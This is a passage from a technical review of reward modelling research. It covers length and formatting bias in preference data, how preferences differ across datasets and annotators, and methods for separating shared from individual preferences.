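Two experiments used altered versions of SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments, and a reward model with one billion parameters. In one, Mao and colleagues kept every pair in which the preferred comment was longer and added a quarter as many in which it was shorter, so the longer comment won 80% of the time. The other added the pairs with reversed labels and length instructions described in the previous section. Further experiments used larger models with unaltered SHP and 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a public collection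 of preference data. These also included RRM, a rival method that adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Training data | Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Small *d* first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer comment wins 80% | Llama, 1 billion | 50.6 | – | 55.8 |
| SHP with length instructions | Llama, 1 billion | 46.4 | – | 51.6 |
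| SHP | Llama, 8 billion | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| SHP | Mistral, 7 billion | 55 | 58 | 64 |
| RLHFlow | Llama, 8 billion | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RLHFlow | Mistral, 7 billion | 66 | 70 | 75 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which usually differed by a point or two, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On RLHFlow, the 8-billion-parameter model improved most in safety, from 67% to 81%, and in reasoning, from 78% to 89%. Its score on ordinary chat, which had little room to improve, rose from 93% to 96%.

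The small models' results are harder to interpret because their accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary training on unaltered SHP gave the small model 52.0%, so making longer comments win 80% of the time lowered its accuracy by only about a point. Training on small *d* first then raised it by five points. Unless SHP already favours long comments heavily, the method must have done more than undo the extra length bias.

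With the length instructions, the method's accuracy was within half a point of the 52.0% achieved with unaltered data. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the method prioritizing the original pairs, which are harder to learn than the added ones. Their plots show the model developing prompt-dependent gaps in the right direction for both kinds of pair. But the plots rely on the same split that guided the training, and RewardBench does not test whether a reward model follows requests for long or short answers. The accuracy could therefore come as much from avoiding the added pairs as from using the prompt better.

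The reward models trained on SHP also led to better policies. When the 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat responses, rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. The length-corrected win rate rose much more, from 35.8% to 44.7%, compared with 41.1% for RRM. So the ordinarily trained reward model had been choosing responses that won partly because of their length, and the new method reduced this. Results were similar for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. When each pair consisted of the responses the reward model scored best and worst, the length-corrected win rate rose from 30.5% to 40.6%.

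These results show that the training method works better than ordinary training on these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that the split is the reason. Mao and colleagues note that one could instead train more on pairs with a small ordinary reward gap, similar to existing methods that focus on hard examples. If *p* is high, *d* is nearly the same as the ordinary gap, so the two approaches would select nearly the same pairs. The experiments don't compare the two, so some or all of the improvement might come from focusing on hard pairs, whatever made them hard.

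### Scores for combinations that nobody judged

A pair of responses usually appears under only one prompt, so people have labeled the pair only under that prompt. The reward model extrapolates the gaps under all other prompts. The prompt-free gap therefore describes the reward model, and it describes human preferences only if the model's scores are right for the combinations of prompt and response that nobody judged.

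*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats preference learning as a problem of causal inference. Each prompt with its two responses is like a medical treatment, and the annotator's choice is like the outcome. Observed outcomes can reveal the effect of every treatment only if every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and often only one person has judged each. A reward model can still generalise if a few underlying features, such as the kind of task and the conciseness of the answer, determine people's choices. The data must then contain every combination of those features, but not every combination of texts.

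When combinations of qualities are missing from the training data, a reward model can fail in ways that an ordinary test doesn't reveal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated choices based on truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the natural level in their dataset, reward models predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on new pairs of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was reversed.

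They found a larger failure in an experiment with HH-RLHF, which has one set of prompts for judging helpfulness and another for judging harmlessness. They trained reward models to predict both kinds of judgment, using simulated labels for the combinations of prompt set and standard missing from the original data. When the training data contained only the original combinations, accuracy on the others was below 55%, barely better than guessing. It improved as they added more of the missing combinations. The split relies on the same kind of extrapolation, but to missing pairings of prompts with responses rather than of prompts with standards of judgment.

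Mao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They don't apply their method to the rewards implied by a DPO-trained policy, because those can become very unstable when a response doesn't belong to the prompt. An ordinary reward model may be more stable, but its training data don't contain such mismatched pairs either.

A reward model that neglects the prompt will make human preferences look more universal than they are. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to Arena prompts that responses should be nonsense and ratings random. A model that followed it would agree with the original human choices half the time. UltraRM, a public reward model, agreed with 72% of them, compared with 77% without the instruction. If we computed *d* from such scores, much of each gap would count as prompt-free, although anyone who followed the instruction would have judged differently.

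Datasets that pair the same responses with several suitable prompts would allow a better test. In the reversal examples by Pitis and colleagues, *d* would be exactly zero if a reward model's gaps in the two contexts were equal and opposite and the contexts had equal weight. UltraRM chose correctly 88% of the time when the context was a short statement of what mattered, so its *d* would probably be close to zero on many pairs. On the benchmark by Zhou and Li, the best model chose the right response from four options 49% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Such data also avoid the recipe-and-mortgage problem, because every response is at least on topic under every prompt. Mao and colleagues did not test their split on data of this kind.

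Training on this kind of data may also help reward models use the prompt. After Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture that included their reversal examples, its accuracy on new ones rose from 87% to 98.5%. The one-billion-parameter model, by contrast, failed on SHP with length instructions. The difference may be due to model size or to the variety of contexts, since the SHP instructions concerned only length.

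### When the two parts don't add

A gap can always be written as *d* plus a remainder, but this additive form fails in a more important sense when a feature of the response has no effect independent of the prompt. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, each task has a best level of conciseness, which is higher for summaries than for creative writing, and the reward falls as a response moves away from that level in either direction.

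Suppose a concise response scores 2 points higher than a fuller one when the task is a summary and 2 points lower when it is a story. In a dataset with 80% summaries, the rule gives the concise response a prompt-free advantage of 1.52. With 80% stories, it gives the fuller response the same advantage, even though the people, responses and reward model are the same. Mao and colleagues accept that the prompt-free part depends on both the reward model and the dataset. Researchers therefore can't compare values of *d* between datasets as if they were properties of the responses.

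Mao and colleagues also tested a reward in which the two parts multiply. Using the prompts and responses in SHP, they simulated a reward equal to the length of a response times a score for how well the response suited the prompt. Their method could not recover the true parts, but most pairs in which the preferred response was shorter still received a small *d*. The training method would therefore have prioritized most of the pairs that counteract a preference for longer responses. This supports using *d* to choose training pairs more than using it as a measurement.

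### A large prompt-free gap is not always prejudice

Some qualities, such as clear grammar, deserve a higher score under almost any prompt. The training method would postpone pairs whose responses differ greatly in such a quality, just as it postpones pairs that the model gets right because of length.

Postponing pairs probably does limited harm to easily learned qualities. The program postpones a pair only after the model has developed a large gap in the right direction, when the model would learn little from that pair in ordinary training anyway. The risk is greater for a quality that the model has only partly learned. The threshold is relative, because dividing values of *d* into two groups always produces a high group, even when all the values are modest. The program could therefore stop using some pairs that teach accuracy or clear writing before the model has learned enough from them.

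The higher RewardBench averages are evidence against a large overall loss, but they can't rule out losses on particular qualities. Both altered datasets concerned length. Mao and colleagues did not run the opposite test of adding a flaw that readers dislike under every prompt, such as misspelling, and checking whether the reward model still learned to penalise it.

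## Which preferences recur across datasets and people?

The split in the previous section describes one reward model on one dataset. Finding out whether a preference recurs requires comparing choices from several datasets, which differ in their prompts, raters and responses. Movva and colleagues compared seven: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF (which concerns safety) and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model. They used a program to find the ways in which paired responses tend to differ, rather than starting from a list of suspected preferences such as length or politeness. They then tested which of these differences predicted which response was preferred.

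### Finding features without a list

As in their test of prediction without prompts, they began by subtracting one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then condensed each difference from 1,536 numbers to 32, most of them zero. Leaving out constant terms,

$$z = \text{sparse}\big(W(e_A - e_B)\big), \qquad e_A - e_B \approx D z$$

Here *e_A* and *e_B* are the two embeddings. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *D* so that *Dz* is as close as possible to the original difference. The sparse step keeps the largest entries of *z*, about four per pair on average, and sets the others to zero. With so few entries, the network does best if each one represents a difference that many pairs share, such as emoji in one response and none in the other. An entry is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when B does. This step does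 not use the human labels.

The features come without names. To name each one, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature had a large value and wrote a phrase describing how the two responses differed. A second model then judged which response in each of 300 other pairs better fitted the description. Movva and colleagues generated five descriptions per feature, kept the one that best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the match could have been due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so a name is a rough guide to what a feature measures.

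Finally, they fitted a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where ℓ is the difference in word count. They report each effect as the difference in predicted win rate between responses with more of the feature and responses with less, at equal length. An effect of +20 points means that in an otherwise even contest, the response with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time.

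Together, the sparse features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 on the five main datasets, compared with 0.766 for the fine-tuned reward models. The features nearly matched the reward model on Arena (0.700 against 0.716) but fell far short of it on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). They therefore miss most of what makes choices in HH-RLHF predictable, and comparing features between datasets can't show whether the part they miss recurs.

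The features concern things that annotators notice. Some people in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and an AI judge matched 60% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the four features most active in the pair. The judge matched only 33% when given four inactive features instead.

### A dataset can only measure the differences it contains

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which concern differences that occur between paired responses, from expressed preferences, which concern differences that also predict the label. If both responses in every pair have headings, for example, researchers can't tell from the labels whether people like headings.

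How the responses in a dataset differ depends on how its creators generated them. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew responses independently from 21 models, and the responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses reflecting diverse values, which are similar in style but differ in content. For example, one might recommend luxury hotels and another cheap ones, or one might offer practical steps and another a change of mindset. A preference for substantive answers about abortion can therefore appear in PRISM, and a preference about luxury in Community Alignment, even if the two groups of annotators have the same tastes.

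The way responses are generated can also create a preference, which probably explains the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment, but the annotator chose one about tuxedos. A model prompted for diverse values will produce many such digressions, so sustainability becomes associated with rejected responses. The penalty might have been much smaller if responses had raised sustainability only where it was relevant.

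People may still care about a feature that is missing from a dataset's results, because the responses may not differ enough to test it. At most, a recurring preference is one that has the same sign wherever the responses do differ enough.

### Two preferences that recur

By that standard, Movva and colleagues found only two features that predicted preference consistently: direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting.

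Direct answers are preferred in four datasets. In Community Alignment, a response with concrete suggestions gains 36 points over one that turns the request into an ethical or philosophical discussion. In PRISM, an informative answer gains 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, and the corresponding gain in the Tulu data is 41 points. In HH-RLHF, giving advice instead of asking a clarifying question gains only 7 points.

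The autoencoder takes only the responses as input, so it can detect whether an answer is concrete but not whether it addresses the question. Because the two usually go together, a reward model trained on these choices could learn to favour concrete suggestions even when a user wants a philosophical discussion. A preference for relevance, which depends on the prompt, would then become a preference for practical advice regardless of the prompt.

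The evidence for a formatting preference covers fewer datasets, and the preference is strong in some datasets but weak or unmeasured in others. Responses that use prose instead of lists lose 48 points in Community Alignment. Markdown formatting gains 19 points on Arena, and responses without it lose 13 in the Tulu data. Movva and colleagues say other datasets have similar features. But none of the 24 named features in HH-RLHF concerns formatting, and in PRISM a response without lists or steps gains 5 points, an effect small enough to be noise.

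### Preferences that reverse

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't correspond exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues picked 12 features general enough to occur in several of them and had a language model judge which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Like jokes, an informal tone and a critical stance that stresses harms had effects that changed sign between datasets. An informal tone helped considerably on Arena but hurt in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of the 12 features. The critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

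The table gives effect sizes for the closest features from the separate analyses of each dataset. The features are worded differently, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Subject | Dataset | What the response does | Effect on win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Reddit | Jokes instead of giving guidance | +3 |
| Jokes | Tulu | Stays serious, without humour | −12 |
| Tone | Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
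| Tone | PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Tone | HH-RLHF | Uses a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| Hedging | Arena | Frames the answer cautiously, without commitment | −21 |
| Hedging | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| Hedging | PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| Hedging | PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
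| Hedging | Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 |
| Refusals | Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Refusals | HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Refusals | PKU-SafeRLHF | Complies with a harmful request | −34 |
| Refusals | Tulu | Complies with a request that breaks content rules | +10 |

The results for hedging conflict less than they first appear to, because the effect of a hedge seems to depend on what it replaces. In both HH-RLHF and PRISM, people disliked uncertainty that took the place of an answer. PRISM's annotators also disliked definite opinions, but they were discussing contested subjects, where a balanced response still counts as an answer. In Community Alignment, making advice conditional on the user's circumstances had almost no effect. A single "hedging" feature would mix these cases.

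Preferences about refusals conflict more sharply across datasets, but not necessarily because people have different values. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so someone who asks for explicit fiction has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal. HH-RLHF had raters judge harmlessness on a separate set of prompts. The same person could therefore vote for compliance on Arena and for refusal in HH-RLHF.

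A preference confined to one dataset can still strongly affect a reward model. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena chose the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other tests. The same correction changed Arena's ranking of language models, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points.

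Developers often combine preference datasets for training. A single reward model then has to fit both Arena's votes against refusals and HH-RLHF's votes for them. It could learn which kinds of request belong to which dataset, or the two signals could partly cancel.

### What the comparison leaves out

The regressions hold length constant, so they can't show whether a preference for length recurs. This control also makes features that overlap with length hard to interpret. On Reddit, for example, concise and direct advice gains 31 points at equal length and long, detailed explanations gain 29, but it is hard to picture two comments of the same length that differ mainly in how long and detailed they are.

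Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide only a partial check in *Feedback Forensics*, because they did not control for length. They had a language model judge which response in each pair showed more of a given trait and compared its judgments with people's choices. Each trait's score is roughly the share of all pairs in which the response with more of the trait won, minus the share in which it lost. On 10,000 English conversations from Arena, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Refusals scored only −0.05, but this doesn't contradict the 31-point effect above, because the measure gives little weight to rare traits.

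Findeis and colleagues found similar preferences for verbosity, confidence and factual correctness in PRISM, but its annotators preferred more polite and less casual language. That difference agrees with the reversal in tone, and the similar results for verbosity suggest that it is a recurring preference when length is free to vary. But formatted answers also tend to be less concise, so these figures can't separate a preference for lists from a preference for length.

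The analysis also covered MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses. All favoured verbosity and formatting, but to different degrees. Verbosity scored about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups can therefore share a preference but differ in its strength, and some developers may be strengthening the preference for verbosity by using a model's labels in place of experts'.

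Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their study also can't show how style compares with correctness. They removed non-English prompts too. In PRISM, they compared only the best- and worst-rated of several responses, which probably makes the effects there larger than in datasets with ordinary pairs. All the effects are correlations, so people may have been responding to something that accompanies a feature rather than to the feature itself. This matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because a model can learn a correlate as easily as a cause.

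### How much do annotators differ?

An effect for a whole dataset can hide disagreement. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and many annotators judged enough pairs for Movva and colleagues to estimate their preferences separately. They fitted the regression to each annotator and then estimated how much the true weights vary, allowing for the noise in the individual estimates. The model is

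$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

where β_{j,a} is annotator *a*'s weight on feature *j*, β_j is the average weight, and τ_j is the standard deviation between annotators. If the weights really are normally distributed, the two numbers also imply what share of people lean against the majority, as the last column below shows.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation | Implied minority |
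|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

The first row is consistent with their own estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. The average annotator prefers lists and direct suggestions almost equally strongly, but nearly five times as many people go against the majority on lists as on direct suggestions. So of the two preferences that recur across datasets, only the one for direct answers is nearly universal in this dataset.

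Low variation can also mean that a feature hardly matters. The weights that varied least were for subjects such as food and outdoor activities, where the average weight was also close to zero.

Movva and colleagues ranked features by variation in two separate halves of the annotators. The rankings correlated at 0.77, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. Attitudes to lists varied with age, education and gender, and attitudes to sustainability varied with country and politics. Learning an annotator's personal weight for paragraphs and lists from 16 conversations improved the AUC on their other conversations by only about one point, partly because this feature occurs in only 16% of pairs.

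Results from PRISM are similar. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analysed 1,396 of its participants and found stable differences in how they weighted concrete features, especially length. But the participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate each person's weights well. Adding personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved it by 1.11 points.

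### Rewards as weighted sums of common dimensions

Studying one feature at a time requires a list of features and many judgments from each person. Factor methods instead assume that people differ along a few common dimensions and learn the dimensions from the choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward of user *i* as

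$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

The base functions φ are the same for everyone, but the weights λ vary from person to person. For example, one base function might score how formal a response is. A user who likes formality would have a positive weight on that function, and a user who dislikes it would have a negative weight.

The method learns base functions shared by all users and a set of weights for each user. It first arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table by a few underlying patterns, gives a first guess at the weights and base functions. Training then adjusts both to fit the choices under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights have to be learned, which takes 10 to 20 comparisons.

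Many different sets of dimensions give the same rewards, so a dimension that everyone weights similarly isn't necessarily a universal part of preference. Suppose Ana's reward is directness plus half of formality, and Ben's is directness minus half of formality. Directness looks universal, since both give it a weight of 1. But we could instead use their two reward functions as the dimensions. Ana's weights would then be 1 and 0, Ben's would be 0 and 1, and they would have no dimension in common, though every prediction would be the same. Shenfeld and colleagues note this ambiguity and treat it as a problem for stable training.

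The average of the users' rewards is the same in both descriptions, and for Ana and Ben it is directness alone. A factor model can therefore identify what a group wants on average and how each person differs from that average, but the average depends on who is in the group. If there were three people like Ana for every one like Ben, the average would include some formality.

Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence about people than their method might suggest. Separating dimensions requires several users to judge the same pairs, but the way PRISM was collected prevents this. The researchers therefore used language models to simulate PRISM's participants judging the same responses, giving 50 judgments for each prompt. Accuracy improved little beyond about six dimensions. That could mean human tastes are fairly simple, but it could equally reflect how language models simulate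 them.

The dimensions were named only for a fully synthetic dataset of 84 users, built from seven attributes such as length. GPT-4 suggested names that resemble those attributes, such as formal versus informal and concise versus elaborate. The method can evidently recover dimensions that are present in the data, but this result doesn't show which ones exist in people.

In a small trial with human judges, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, and the method then rewrote GPT-4o's answers to suit each person. The volunteers preferred the rewritten versions to GPT-4o's standard answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some of the improvement may have come from changes that nearly all of them liked, so a comparison with answers adjusted to the average volunteer would have been a harder test.

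### What principal components measure

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for dimensions of preference without knowing who made each choice in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For every pair, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward model, which scores a response by how far its embedding lies along that direction.

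They applied this to about 550,000 pairs, some labeled by people and some by GPT models. The first component had the highest overall accuracy. Using embeddings from a two-billion-parameter reward model, it scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data (73.3%). Later components did better on particular qualities. The tenth chose correctly in 96% of cases that called for humour, compared with 69% for the ordinary model. Luo and colleagues tested 100 components and reported the best for each quality, but luck can't explain a figure that high. If all 100 had guessed at random on 80 test cases, the best would have scored only about 64%.

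One might take the first component for the universal part and the later ones for more specialised tastes. There is a basic obstacle to this reading. The components come from the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[z z^\top\big]$$

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns *z* into −*z*, which leaves *zz*ᵀ unchanged, so the matrix would be the same if every label were reversed or chosen at random. In Movva and colleagues' terms, principal components describe measurable preferences, meaning the ways responses differ, but not which differences people reward.

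Luo and colleagues argue that the components approximate what a Bradley-Terry model would learn, but they assume that the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses average to zero. A preference shared across the dataset would make that average nonzero. If the average is zero, a Bradley-Terry model that is linear in these embeddings fits best when all its weights are zero, so it learns no preference.

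The first component probably predicts choices well because the embeddings came from a model already trained on preferences, where the largest differences between responses are likely to be the ones that affect the model's score. The method also uses labels later to weight the components. For each quality in a set of context-dependent examples, Luo and colleagues used five labeled pairs to combine 100 components, which raised accuracy from 71% to 90%. Combining 100 random directions in the same way gave 85%, so most of the gain came from adapting to a few examples rather than from the particular directions used.

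Those examples were the synthetic reversals by Pitis and colleagues, so a component that does well on humour shows only that some requests call for humour. It can't show that some people like humour more than others, because the training data don't identify the annotators. Principal components are also hard to name. When Movva and colleagues ran their naming procedure on 32 of them, only about five received a description that passed the test, compared with about 20 of the autoencoder's features.

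### Separating the average from the individual

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build the distinction between the average and the individual into a factor model and fit it to real people's choices. They write user *u*'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here *e(x, y)* is an embedding of the prompt and response together, and the columns of *V* are the common dimensions. The whole population shares the weights $\bar{w}$, and δ_u is the user's deviation from them. If every δ_u is zero, everyone has the same reward, though it may still depend on the prompt because the embedding includes the prompt.

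The analysis covered 200 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 pairs each. The Skywork reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64% of their choices, and the fitted model predicted 67%. Removing the personal terms changed the fitted model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The population weights worked just as well for 60 annotators left out of the fitting, and learning personal weights from 5 to 50 pairs never improved the predictions.

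A failure to find personal tastes could be due to the method, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on tastes they had planted. When they altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong disagreement, but the test doesn't rule out the weaker disagreements that Movva and colleagues measured. A person who consistently prefers paragraphs can still choose like everyone else in most pairs, either because the responses don't differ in that way or because one is better overall.

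They also found an extreme case of a spurious feature that looked universal. The published code for LoRe, an earlier factor method, accidentally put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response. Models trained on the output predicted about 98% of new choices, because picking the response without brackets worked for every user and prompt. After the error was corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%.

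Eldagla and colleagues then checked whether the preferences people share in one dataset also hold in another. The population reward fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original Skywork model and 70.5% for the reward fitted to Community Alignment itself. This is partly because PRISM is a harder dataset to fit, since even its own choices are predicted only 63.3% of the time. They also split Community Alignment's annotators into two separate groups and fitted a reward to each. One group's reward predicted the other group's choices with accuracy within 0.2 points of that group's own reward. In these data, accuracy fell far more between datasets than between groups of people within the same dataset.

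## Are length, formatting, tone and hedging valued alike in every context?

A preference for longer answers can appear in several datasets without it being clear whether people like length itself or the extra information that longer answers usually contain. The same doubt applies to formatting, tone and hedging. Researchers can try to resolve it by giving two responses the same content and varying the style, or by keeping the words the same and changing the task or the medium. A feature that people want for its own sake should keep its effect in both kinds of test.

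### Length and the gains from training

Length first drew attention because it seemed to explain much of what RLHF achieved. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains answers to general questions compared by people, Stack contains answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated labels. Training raised the reward in all three cases and also made the responses longer.

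To see how much of the gain came from length, they sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also trained models with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response has exactly the target length of *L* tokens. A simpler comparison method draws eight responses from the original model and keeps the longest. The win rates in the table are against the original model, in per cent.

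| Dataset | Tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Ordinary RLHF | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63 | 64 | 52 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. Only about 2% of the gain remained after accounting for length, and that figure is rough because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty on drift kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained. Stack's responses were already near the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

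The length-only reward did about as well as a real reward model on all three datasets, but length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift prevented repetition and led the model to write more descriptively. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of people, so these win rates may also reflect those models' bias towards longer answers.

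An experiment with real people later found a similar pattern. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset two years after they first rated chatbots. Each wrote an opening prompt, saw responses from four unnamed versions of Llama and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four and rated each conversation out of 100.

A version of Llama trained on the pooled preferences of PRISM's participants had 1.31 times the original Llama's odds of being the first choice. Controlling for response length reduced the ratio to 1.02, effectively removing the advantage. In ratings given after the full conversation, controlling for length reduced the model's lead from 4.3 points to 2.5, which was still statistically significant. Length therefore explains much more of the first impression than of the final judgment. It may explain even less of the final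 judgment than these figures suggest, because people may write more to a model they already like, which makes the conversation longer.

Each additional 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. That is a large effect, but the responses were short, averaging about 260 to 360 characters depending on the model. Another 100 characters therefore meant about a third more text, which might include a concrete suggestion that a shorter answer lacked. Adding 100 characters to a two-page answer would probably matter much less.

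### What longer answers contain

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. They divide the quality of a response *y* to a prompt *x*, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

$$Q(x,y) \propto D(x,y) + H(x,y)$$

*D* is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the response acceptable. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and by definition doesn't depend on length. *H* is the amount of information, measured as conditional entropy. It rises roughly with the variety of a response's content, so repeating a paragraph lengthens the response without adding information.

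They tested the idea on the 805 requests in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and judged each one against its own ordinary answer. In some tests, the amount of information stayed about the same while other qualities changed. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. In these tests, longer answers had no advantage when the amount of information was held fixed.

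This result supports the account, but the judge was a language model, and the test was not repeated with human judges. The longer answers were also visibly defective because they contained the same text three times. Padding that reads naturally, such as a restatement of the question or a polite summary, would be a fairer test of whether length alone impresses readers.

People did judge a related comparison, between answers of roughly equal length that contained different amounts of information. The 25 participants were researchers and professionals in the technology industry, and five of them judged each part of the data. They compared the answers GPT-4 gave under special instructions first with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, and then with answers from the same 200-word range. The table shows the percentage of the time they preferred the specially instructed answer.

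| Instruction to GPT-4 | Against ordinary answers | Against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 |

If the instruction made no difference, each figure would be 50. Matching the lengths removed about half of the difference in every row. The other half can't come from large differences in length, though smaller differences remained. For example, a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range, which may be why concise answers still did badly.

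The half that disappeared is harder to interpret because matching the length of answers also brings the amounts of information closer, and we can't tell which of these changes mattered to people. Matching length also did little for concise answers from two other models. Those from Llama 3 70B won 5.7% of comparisons with ordinary GPT-4 answers and 7.2% with answers of similar length, while those from Qwen1.5 72B won 9.2% and 8.6%. But both models were compared with GPT-4, so they might have lost most comparisons at any length.

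Making answers longer helps only up to a point. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same requests in five length ranges and also used it as the judge.

| Average length (words) | Entropy per answer | Win rate against ordinary answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7 |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3 |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6 |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2 |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0 |

Each step adds less information than the one before, which fits the account. But between the last two rows, information still rises while the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, since very long answers become less consistent. That may be true, but they have no separate measure of desirability, so they could explain any unexpected fall the same way. Entropy is also a crude measure of what a reader learns, because an irrelevant fact adds as much to it as a useful one.

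How much information a reader wants depends on the request. In one AlpacaEval example, the user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 as judge chose a response with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred a much shorter one. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but on requests like this, a reward model that favors length in general would misjudge what people prefer.

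### The same words read and heard

If people value length only for the information it brings, they should value it equally whether they read an answer or listen to it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested this with 100 prompts from PRISM and two responses to each. Some participants read the responses, and others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. After attention checks, 94 participants remained, and each response had about nine ratings in each medium, on a scale from 1 to 100.

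Both readers and listeners rated longer responses higher, but the effect was larger for readers. The same increase in length added 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, a difference that is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). In a smaller follow-up with 30 of the prompts, listeners also heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it, and the effect of length fell almost to zero.

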